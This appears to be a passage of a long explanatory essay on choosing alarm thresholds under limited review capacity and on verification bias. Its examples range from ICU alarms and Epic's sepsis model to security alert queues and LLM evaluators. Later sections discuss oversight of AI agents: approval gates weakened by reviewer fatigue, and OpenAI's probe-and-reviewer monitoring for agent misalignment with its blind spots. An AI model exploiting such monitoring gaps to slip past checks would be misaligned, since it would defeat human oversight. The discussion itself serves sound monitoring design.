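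In 2015, PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, and the Computing in Cardiology conference held a competition to develop such programs. The organisers collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms from intensive care monitors made by three manufacturers. According to *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction*, the recordings came from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. Each recording contained five minutes of signals before the alarm, including two electrical traces of the heart and at least one pulse signal, from an artery or a sensor on the skin.

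A team of experts labelled every alarm true or false. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* gives their definitions. For example, asystole meant no heartbeat for at least four seconds, and extreme bradycardia meant a heart rate below 40 for five beats in a row. Competitors could study 750 of the alarms, while the organisers kept the other 500, from different patients, hidden for the test.

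They scored each entry by the formula

score = (true alarms kept + false alarms suppressed) / (true alarms kept + false alarms suppressed + false alarms kept + 5 × true alarms suppressed).

A suppressed true alarm therefore counts five times as much in the denominator as a false alarm that the program keeps. The winning programs suppressed 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the true ones, as *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports. When programs could also use the 30 seconds after the alarm, they suppressed 80% of the false alarms and only 1% of the true ones. If 200 of the 500 test alarms were true, these results would give the following scores:

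| Program | True alarms suppressed | False alarms kept | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suppresses nothing | 0 | 300 | 40% |
| Suppresses everything | 200 | 0 | 23% |
| Winning results, no extra time | 16 | 36 | 79% |
| Winning results, 30 more seconds | 2 | 60 | 86% |

The extra 30 seconds made the programs better at telling true alarms from false ones and did not merely shift their threshold. Under the normal model, d′ rises from about 2.6 to 3.2. As with an alarm delay, some events that would have been missed trigger a late alarm instead, but half a minute is a long time to wait during asystole.

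The penalty for suppressing a true alarm was also fairly mild. Because the factor of five applies only in the denominator, a program with a score of about 80% loses as much from suppressing one true alarm as from keeping 4.2 false ones. It scores highest by suppressing any alarm with less than a 19% chance of being true. A hospital that thinks a missed cardiac arrest is hundreds of times as bad as a needless visit would need a much more cautious program, which would leave more false alarms.

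The test set also had only 500 alarms, so 1% of the true ones is at most five, and the rate at which such a program would silence true alarms in a large hospital remains very uncertain. Every recording in the competition began with an alarm, so the results leave out emergencies that the monitors missed, which a program that only suppresses alarms cannot recover. If a monitor flags 95% of lethal rhythms and the program suppresses 8% of those true alarms, staff are alerted to only about 87% of lethal rhythms.

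Some tests include no true alarms. Misro and colleagues tried their software on 98 simulated false alarms, and it suppressed 82 (83.7%). A program that suppressed every alarm would have scored 100%. The researchers present the result as a test of whether the design works, not of clinical performance, and plan a trial on 200 real cases.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A hospital with a poor detector can have both too many alarms and too many misses. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented example in these hospital studies. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour of delay in treatment was associated with 4% higher mortality. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018. The model uses a patient's record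 to calculate a sepsis risk score between 0 and 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study, evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model raised alerts for 18% of the patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

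No threshold would have solved this. If about 6% of the patients had sepsis, as in a later study at the same hospital, one alert in nine was correct and the false-positive rate was about 17%. With a recall of 33%, that gives a d′ of 0.5. Under the normal model, the hospital could have caught 80% of the sepsis cases only by flagging 63% of the patients without sepsis. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would have caught 13% of the cases.

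Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. The threshold was indeed low, as Michigan's staff received alerts at a score of 6 out of 100, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. This answers the complaint about too many alerts but not the one about missed cases, because with a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it did miss.

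Epic also told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. This is a fair point, since flagging patients whom doctors have already recognised doesn't help. But the model flagged about 6,900 hospitalisations, or 38 for each of these patients, and staff would have found them only if they took the alerts seriously. In Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which use of its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. That association could also reflect other improvements in care.

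Part of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. According to Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), the lead researcher considered Epic's definition, based on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful in treating patients, but did not think the company's analysis was wrong. Timing mattered because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the score could rise because of that suspicion and then look like an early warning. In a later study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the model did no better than chance using only data from before patients received treatment or tests.

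Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different statistical method and adjusts to each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. To compare the hospitals, the researchers chose the threshold at each one that caught 60% of the cases:

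| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly a better detector. At the same recall, its precision was 13 to 26%, compared with 7 to 14% for the old version. At Michigan, it detected 60% of cases at roughly the same false-positive rate at which the old version had detected 33% in the 2021 study, though the two studies defined and selected their cases differently. A threshold of 14 at Michigan gave the same recall as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts or miss far more cases than it expected.

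Even so, four cases in ten went unflagged at these thresholds. The excluded patients developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and the model can't score them reliably. If they counted as misses, recall would fall to between 42% and 54%. Doctors may well recognise many of these patients without the model's help. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version saves lives.

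They also simulated a rule that silences further alerts for a patient for eight hours after the first. Alerts fell substantially, but precision remained low, because silencing removes repeated alerts without making the detector more accurate. It also means that a nurse who wrongly dismisses the first alert won't get another for eight hours.

In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

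## Choosing a threshold when reviewers are limited

The cost rule put the best threshold for the transcript classifier at 2.27, on the assumption that someone reads about 11,700 alarms a day. Few companies have enough staff for that. If reviewers can't examine every alarm, the number of harmful transcripts they catch is

events caught = events present × recall at the threshold × probability that someone properly reviews a correct alarm.

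A higher threshold lowers the second factor and raises the third, so the best threshold is the one that makes the product largest.

Suppose that the company's reviewers can examine 500 alarms a day, take them in random order and recognise every harmful transcript they examine. The probability of a review is then 500 divided by the number of alarms, or 100% if there are fewer than 500:

| Threshold | Alarms a day | Chance of a review | Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmful transcripts caught |
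|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 22,830 | 2.2% | 84 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 36% | 50 | 18 |
| 3.3 | 521 | 96% | 38 | 37 |
| 4 | 48 | 100% | 16 | 16 |

At a threshold of 2, the classifier misses 16 harmful transcripts, and reviewers don't respond to another 82 that it flags. At a threshold of 4, reviewers respond to every harmful transcript it flags, but the classifier misses 84 and the reviewers are idle 90% of the time.

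Reviewers catch the most when the threshold is about 3.31, where the classifier produces exactly as many alarms as they can review. Below that threshold, they catch 500 × precision, which rises with the threshold. Above it, they already review every alarm, so raising the threshold only adds misses.

### Taking the highest scores first

Reviewers who take alarms in random order ignore the scores. If they instead start with the highest score and work down, they read the same 500 transcripts whether the threshold is 2 or 3.3, and catch about 38 harmful ones. Their capacity sets the effective threshold at 3.31, so the official threshold matters only if it is higher and leaves them with fewer than 500 alarms to read.

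So the real threshold can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If traffic doubles to two million transcripts, 200 of them harmful, and the company hires no more reviewers, its staff can read only the transcripts that score above about 3.5. They catch 30% of the harmful transcripts instead of 38%.

Security operations centres, the teams that review alerts about an organisation's computers and networks, can have much longer queues. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alerts from one such centre, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, between 2018 and 2022. Its nine staff received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. If all nine had done nothing else for eight hours a day, each would have had 2 to 11 seconds per alert. From 2020, the centre let a router respond to some alerts automatically,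 for example by blocking the address they came from.

About 0.01% of the alerts were linked to successful attacks. Another 49% were correct matches with a legitimate explanation, and at least 27% came from attacks that failed, so most of the queue was nonactionable rather than false. Even by reading every alert, staff could not have caught all 11 successful attacks in the period, because four were undetectable from the network alerts.

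Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested how well ranking works for such queues. Risk-based alerting usually adds up the risk from all the alerts about one machine or user and notifies an analyst when the total exceeds a threshold. A fixed threshold usually produces too many or too few notifications, so the researchers instead ranked the alerts so that analysts could work down the list until they ran out of time. The ranking combined an alert's severity with four patterns in the surrounding alerts, such as several different types of alert on the same machine within an hour.

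One example is a team that can review only the top 10% of alerts. In the two datasets where attacks were rarest, the ranking put 43 of 44 true alerts in the top 10% in the first and 50 of 51 in the second, compared with about 29 and 8 if alerts were sorted by severity. Even with the better ranking, only about one in 21 of the alerts the team reviewed in the first dataset would be true.

Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, though the ranking did just as well on the one from a real company. The ranking used alerts from both before and after the one it was scoring, which is a problem in practice because it means waiting half an hour or more for a score. When it used only earlier alerts, the average area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.75, hardly better than the 0.72 for ranking by severity alone.

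A poor ranking can do worse than random order. *CT0* (2026) describes a test in which a learned model ranked 47,064 groups of alerts for a team that could review about a quarter of them. The model placed only 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks in the quarter to be reviewed. Ranking by the number of alerts alone placed 42.4% there, and a random order would have placed about 25%. The model had little information, since it saw only the type of alert and a rough count.

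### Reviewers who become less reliable

Real reviewers miss some harmful transcripts, and they may miss a larger share as the number of alarms grows. If they do, the best threshold is higher than the one that gives them as many alarms as they have time to review. Suppose reviewers recognise nearly all harmful transcripts when they have only a few alarms, and this share falls steadily to 50% at 500 alarms. With 500 alarms, they catch 19 harmful transcripts. Raising the threshold to 3.5 cuts the alarms to 264, and they catch 23.

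*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated such a decline for approval gates, which pause a coding agent before a risky action until a person approves it. Turan collected 125 actions, such as installing a package or deploying code, and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. A guard that combined fixed rules with a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent actions scoring at or above a threshold to a reviewer.

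The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it or if the tired reviewer approves it. Turan tried different thresholds to find the share of escalated actions that let the least danger through:

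| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Because the reviewer tired, the guard did best when it escalated only 80 to 90 of the 125 actions. If the reviewer never tired, escalating all of them would let nothing through.

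This result follows directly from the assumed decline. The study had no human reviewers, and Turan calls it a modelling result rather than a finding about real people. Under the formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 who sees all 125 actions approves 80% of any dangerous actions among the last 35. The decline also depends only on the number of reviews, whereas people in experiments seem to respond at least partly to how often the alarms are correct.

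Turan also had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and measured how far they agreed on what is risky. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe.

A real gate would probably need to escalate a much smaller share of actions than 64 to 72%. Two thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, so most escalations were worth making. If nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, escalating that many would make the reviewer less reliable by having them review actions that didn't need it.

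The order of the reviews also matters. In this model, an unnecessary review does harm only if it tires the reviewer before a dangerous action comes up. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, escalating more would never let more dangerous actions through. A team that reads transcripts afterwards can sort them this way, but this is harder at an approval gate, where the agent is waiting for an answer.

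### Adding a second check

A company can put a slower, more expensive check between the classifier and its reviewers. An alarm then reaches a person only if both stages flag the transcript, so their rates multiply:

combined recall = first stage's recall × second stage's recall,

combined false-positive rate = first stage's false-positive rate × second stage's false-positive rate.

Suppose the classifier keeps its threshold of 2, and a second check flags 90% of the harmful transcripts the classifier flagged and 1% of the harmless ones it flagged. Combined recall is 0.84 × 0.90, or 76%, and the 22,750 false alarms fall to about 230. Reviewers can read every transcript that is still flagged and catch 76 harmful ones, twice as many as before, although the second check misses eight that the classifier flagged.

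The gain depends on how well the second check clears harmless transcripts that the classifier flagged. Whatever made the classifier flag a harmless transcript may well make the second check flag it too. If the second check flags 10% of the harmless transcripts instead of 1%, about 2,350 alarms remain, and reviewing 500 of them in random order catches only 16 harmful transcripts.

*Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a cascade's recall can't exceed that of its first stage. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, and the second can remove most of the extra false alarms.

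*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models automatic detectors followed by a human analyst who recognises 90% of attacks. The detectors catch 98.4% of attacks and wrongly flag 14.3% of harmless events. If the analyst reviews every alarm, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7% and detection falls to 88.5%. If the analyst has time for only 12% of the alarms, detection is 97.1% and the false-alarm rate is 12.6%. These figures imply that an unreviewed alarm triggers action automatically, which is why more review lowers detection in this model. In the transcript example, nothing happens after an unreviewed alarm, so more review raises the number caught.

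Language-model agents can also serve as the second stage. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack on a test network. The attack had caused 225 of them. For each alert, the agent could search the surrounding logs before dismissing it or escalating it to an analyst. Five common designs, all using GPT-4.1, dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. If a detector catches 90% of attacks, adding even the best of these agents would reduce that to 54%.

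The agents often took an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. When their searches found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Having an agent review its own decision made the results worse. One design changed 95 decisions on review, 79 of which had originally been right.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. It dismissed only 3.1% of the attack alerts while escalating 18.4% of all alerts. But they had designed it after studying failures on the same alerts. Most of the attack alerts were also easy to identify, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 and no harmless alerts. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no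 false alarms.

Attacks were also far more common in the test than in a real queue. The system wrongly escalated about 1.2% of the harmless alerts. If a queue received 100,000 alerts each day and ten were true, that rate would leave nearly 1,200 false alarms a day.

According to Ndichu and colleagues, filters in working security centres typically have to suppress fewer than 2% of true alerts, but researchers have tested few of the published systems in such centres. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes one of the tested systems, which reduced the alerts shown to analysts by 61% over six months, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. This reduction is useful, but it would still leave the supercomputing centre with 9,400 to 52,000 alerts a day.

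### Grouping alarms by account or incident

One attack can set off many alarms. In November 2021, an attacker took over a database server at the supercomputing centre and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. Yang and colleagues matched about 1,100 alerts to that server, 1,069 of them of the same type. Grouping these alerts into a single incident gives an analyst one case to investigate instead of about 1,100.

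Grouping can also increase recall if finding the account matters more than finding every transcript. Suppose the 100 harmful transcripts include ten from each of ten accounts. At a threshold of 4, the classifier flags only 16% of harmful transcripts, but the chance that it flags at least one of an account's ten is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. Reviewers who read the whole account after any alarm would find about eight of the ten accounts, from fewer than 50 alarms a day. The chance is lower if the errors aren't independent, for example because an attacker who disguises one request well disguises them all.

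Results from real companies are encouraging. Ndichu and colleagues report that DeepCASE, a system that has analysts label groups of similar event sequences instead of single events, reduced the analysts' workload by about 90%. Roelofs (2024) tested a model that combines weak alerts. At a company with more than 50,000 employees, it detected 592 attacks with two false positives, though it can't detect an attack that set off no alert.

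A reviewer who judges alarms in groups may dismiss a whole group because of the harmless cases in it. Sun and colleagues tested group verdicts on a scanner that looks for security holes in websites and groups its findings by web page. Its 91 findings formed about 30 groups. When a language model gave one verdict for each group, the best setting removed 42.9% of the false findings, and the combined system reported 51.7% of the real security holes. With a separate verdict for each finding, the best setting removed 47.6% of the false findings, and the system reported 55.2% of the real holes. The differences amount to a handful of cases, but the reason for them applies generally. Separate verdicts still let a reviewer treat a whole group alike, and they also let the reviewer dismiss the false alarms in a group while keeping the real ones. It is therefore safer to use groups to organise the evidence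 and let reviewers close each alarm separately.

### Better detectors and more reviewers

Raising the classifier's d′ from 3 to 4 would increase the number of harmful transcripts among the 500 highest scores from 38 to about 75, without requiring more reviewers.

In security centres, improving a detector often means writing a better rule. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports that rules for detecting network attacks cause significantly more work if they don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. At one centre, applying this and other design principles reduced the workload while maintaining coverage. Designers expect rules that look for a general sign of an attack to catch more, but these rules also caused more work.

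A quicker fix is to add an exclusion, which stops a rule from alerting in a situation that analysts know is harmless. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

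Some exclusions do little damage, such as those for a program in a protected Windows folder, where an attacker needs special rights to put a file. But 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's path would let an ordinary program escape the rule just by having the right filename. A company that hires more reviewers can easily lower a threshold again, but it can't safely remove an exclusion unless someone remembers why it was added.

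Each additional reviewer tends to catch fewer harmful transcripts than the last. Doubling capacity to 1,000 reviews a day raises the number caught from 38 to 46, and catching 77 would take about 11,700 reviews. The extra reviews may still be worth paying for. Among transcripts ranked near 500th by score, about one in 45 is harmful. If missing a harmful transcript is 1,000 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one, then one more review at that point does, on average, over 20 times as much good as harm.

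## How misses go uncounted after a threshold is raised

Suppose the company in the transcript example raises its classifier's threshold from 2 to 3.3, where its reviewers can almost keep up. False alarms fall from 22,750 a day to 483, and the share of alarms that are correct rises from one in 271 to one in 14. The reviewers' records show both improvements. Misses rise from 16 a day to 62, but the records don't show this, because reviewers label only the transcripts that the classifier flags.

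If the company calculates recall from the labelled transcripts, it divides 38 hits by 38 known harmful transcripts and gets 100%, as it would at any other threshold. If complaints reveal two of the misses, the calculated recall falls to 38 out of 40, or 95%, although the true recall is 38%.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers face the same problem when a test result decides who gets a closer examination. If doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a limit, nobody knows how many men below the limit have cancer. Verification bias is the error in estimated recall that arises when researchers check only flagged cases, or check them far more often than the rest. Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

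Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through the correction for an invented cancer scan with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

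Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so each cancer found among them represents ten. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%. Without the correction, doctors would overestimate both how many cancers the scan finds and how often it alarms healthy people.

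The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients because they had other symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360, and the correction would overstate the misses. A company would make the same error if its reviewers opened unflagged transcripts mainly after complaints.

Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had this bias without their authors recognising it. In another review, 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals had the bias.

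Corrected recall is unreliable when it is based on few confirmed misses. In the scan example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies would raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in a published study of a cervical cancer test, which had no confirmed misses and reported a corrected recall of 100%. One miss would have reduced it to 70%. The estimate was much more stable in a heart-scan study with 32 confirmed misses, where corrected recall was 65% and would have been 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40.

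### What a random check can find

To find misses, the company has to read some transcripts that the classifier did not flag. Suppose it picks 10,000 of them at random. Reading them would take its reviewers 20 days if they did nothing else. About one unflagged transcript in 16,000 is harmful, so the chance of finding none is

(1 − 62 / 999,479)^10,000 = 54%.

The company will more likely than not find nothing, and may conclude that the higher threshold is safe. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives an upper limit on the rate of misses when checks find none. If a share p of the transcripts is harmful, the chance that n random checks find none is about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit for p is 3/n. For 10,000 checks, the limit is 3 in 10,000, or about 300 misses a day among the million transcripts. With 38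 hits and 300 misses, recall would be 11%, so after 20 days of reading the company can say only that its recall is probably between 11% and 100%.

If the check finds one harmful transcript, the estimate is 100 misses a day and a recall of 28%. If it finds two, the estimates are 200 and 16%. No result gives the true figure, because each miss found adds 100 to the estimate. Reviewers would have to read about 161,000 transcripts to find ten misses on average, which would take 322 days.

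The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful transcript they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 600 misses a day. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

### Checking just below the threshold

The classifier's scores show where misses are most common. About 22,300 transcripts a day score between 2 and 3.3, and 46 of them are harmful. A random sample of 2,000 of these would contain about four harmful transcripts on average, compared with 0.12 in a sample of the same size from all unflagged transcripts.

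Because reviewers chose these transcripts from a narrow band, they have to weight what they find by the sampling rate. They read 9% of the band, so each harmful transcript they find there counts for 22,300 / 2,000, or about 11. If they also read every flagged transcript, each of the 38 hits counts once. Four finds in the band then give

estimated recall = 38 / (38 + 4 × 11.2) = 46%.

This is the same correction as for the cancer scan, with a band of scores in place of the patients with normal scans. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how researchers extend it to several tests at once. The estimate is still rough, because in about four samples out of five, reviewers would find between two harmful transcripts, which gives a recall of 63%, and six, which gives 36%.

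The estimate is also too high on average, because it leaves out the 16 harmful transcripts that score below 2. If reviewers read 2,000 of the roughly 977,000 transcripts that score below 2, they have a 3% chance of finding any of the 16. If they do find one, it counts as about 490 harmful transcripts, and the estimated recall drops to 7%.

There may also be more misses at low scores than the normal model predicts. Suppose people who have learned to disguise their requests produce another 50 harmful transcripts a day, and the classifier scores these like harmless ones. About 49 of them would score below 2. The company's true recall would then be 25%, but a sample from the band would still give an estimate of about 45%. Reading more of the band would not reveal those 49, so a company needs to sample the low scores as well.

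A simulation by Cronin and Vickers shows how much it matters to confirm diagnoses in patients with low scores. They simulated 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom had a disease, and a test whose true area under the ROC curve was 0.75. When 60% of the patients had their disease status confirmed, but almost nobody in the lowest 40% of test results did, the middle 95% of the corrected estimates of the area ran from 0.55 to 0.82. When only a sixth as many patients had their status confirmed, but they were spread more evenly over the test results, the range narrowed to 0.68 to 0.82.

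OpenAI monitors its own agents with probes that screen a model's internal activity and a language model that reviews what the probes flag. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), the reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that falls below the probes' threshold. Training runs for OpenAI's most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go directly to the reviewer. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company takes the random sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

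In the transcript example, a 5% sample would contain about 50,000 transcripts a day, including three of the 62 misses. A language model can review that many, but its verdicts can be wrong. If it overlooks the same kind of conduct as the probes, those misses go uncounted. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends validating AI graders against human experts. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

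Trends in the number of flags are hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI tracks misalignment flags while it trains a model, and writes in *How we measure alignment* that its measurements depend on which failures its monitors can detect. If the flags become rarer, the model may be behaving better or misbehaving in ways the monitors miss.

### The area under the curve at low false-positive rates

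A company that can't measure recall on real traffic may rely on a classifier's area under the ROC curve from laboratory tests. A high area can hide very low recall. Suppose a supplier offers a new classifier with an area of 0.987, compared with 0.983 for the old one. Harmless transcripts score as before, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful ones have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

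| Threshold | False alarms a day | Recall, old classifier (area 0.983) | Recall, new classifier (area 0.987) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 158,600 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 66,800 | 93% | 98% |
| 2 | 22,750 | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 50% | 16% |
| 3.3 | 483 | 38% | 5% |

The new classifier has the larger area because it gives very few harmful transcripts a low score. But it also gives few of them a very high score, and the company can review only transcripts with very high scores. At a threshold of 3.3, the new classifier catches five harmful transcripts a day, while the old one catches 38. The new one is better only at thresholds that produce more than 22,750 false alarms a day.

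A supplier should therefore report recall at the false-positive rate the customer will use. To measure it, the supplier needs harmful examples that it found or wrote without the classifier's help, since examples collected from the classifier's alarms would bring back the verification bias.

### Choosing and testing on different data

A threshold nearly always looks better on the data used to choose it. If a company sets the threshold just above the highest score among 1,000 harmless transcripts, it sees no false alarms in that sample. But on average, one new harmless transcript in 1,001 will exceed the threshold. At a million harmless transcripts a day, that is about 1,000 false alarms.

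Recall is also overstated when a team tries many settings and reports the best result. Suppose that 20 settings each have a true recall of 80% and make independent errors. If the team tests them all on the same 50 harmful transcripts, the best will catch about 45, and the team will report a recall of 90%. On new transcripts, that setting would catch 80%. The team can avoid this error by setting aside some labelled cases, testing only the final setting on them, and reporting that result.

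### The MagicSchool evaluators

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and checks their answers with evaluators. Each evaluator is a language model that follows a written rubric for one kind of failure, such as mishandled student safety or excessive praise. Analysts review the flags and decide whether the product needs a change, while a separate system handles urgent problems in real time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to dominate the analysts' queue. When a second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the evaluators had reported over six months, it confirmed only 6% of them.

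The team changed 21 evaluators. It now runs 16 of them three to five times on the same answer and raises a flag only if every run finds a failure. It also chose the most suitable language model for each evaluator and rewrote most of the rubrics, for example so that a doubtful or isolated fault no longer counts. It compared the old and new versions on 2,482 invented conversations, and on a separate set of 570 invented egregious failures:

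| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flags on the 2,482 conversations | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were correct | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Egregious failures caught, worst evaluator | 73.3% | 100% |

False alarms fell by 99%, and the number of correct flags rose. Raising a threshold can't increase the number of correct flags, so this suggests that the evaluators improved. Some of the new rubrics also have stricter wording for the most important failures. But the increase is uncertain because the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the old flags and judged all the new ones by hand. If the rules wrongly dismissed 19 of the 3,978 flags, the old evaluators caught as many real failures as the new ones.

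Checking the old flags also covered some cases below the new threshold. If only 24 of those flags were correct, the new versions can have missed at most 24 real failures that the old ones caught in these conversations. Most companies have weaker evidence than this after they tighten a detector. Failures that neither version flagged remain uncounted because nobody labelled them.

Every evaluator caught all of its egregious failures, but some had as few as 12 to catch. Catching all 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval). For the largest set, with 79 cases, the lower end is 95.4%. The team also used these cases to choose the settings, and for its four most critical evaluators it rejected any setting that missed even one, so those four were certain to get a perfect result on this set. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they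 had no separate test data for the 2,482 conversations either, so the low number of flags may not carry over to new ones.

The egregious set can't show whether the evaluators now miss more of the subtler failures, because the team designed each case to be unambiguous and dropped the borderline ones. In the transcript example, this would be like testing the classifier only on harmful transcripts with a mean score of 6. A threshold of 2 would almost certainly catch every one of 50 such transcripts, and a threshold of 3.3 has an 84% chance of doing so. The test would probably show no difference between the two thresholds, although the higher one raises the company's daily misses from 16 to 62.

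Requiring every run to agree is most likely to miss these subtler failures. If one run detects an obvious failure 99.9% of the time and the runs are independent, five runs all detect it 99.5% of the time. If one run detects a subtler failure half the time, all five detect it only 3% of the time. Runs of the same model tend to make the same errors, so the real loss is probably smaller, but nobody can estimate it from the egregious set. Rohlfs and colleagues make no claim about recall on moderate or borderline failures, and write that the rule would not suit a system that moderates conversations in real time.

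MagicSchool records cases where its runs disagree as lower priority, so analysts could look there for subtler failures. But to save money, an evaluator stops as soon as one run passes the answer. If a run detects a certain failure 80% of the time, the first run will miss it one time in five, and the record will look the same as it would for a sound answer.

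## Thresholds for classifiers that detect misuse of AI models

Like MagicSchool, companies that sell general-purpose language models separate urgent intervention from later review. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate layers. A real-time classifier blocks a request, or passes it to a weaker model, before the user gets a full answer. An offline monitor flags the conversation for a person or another model to review later.

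Classifiers that block responses need different thresholds from classifiers that flag conversations for people to read. When a blocking classifier raises a false alarm, a user is refused an answer to a harmless question. This takes up no reviewer's time, so the thousandth wrongful refusal of the day does about as much harm as the first, and the company can apply the cost rule with a fixed weight for each false alarm. A false alarm from a flagging classifier takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and the user may never hear of it. Because those minutes can't be spent on correct alarms, the best threshold depends on review capacity.

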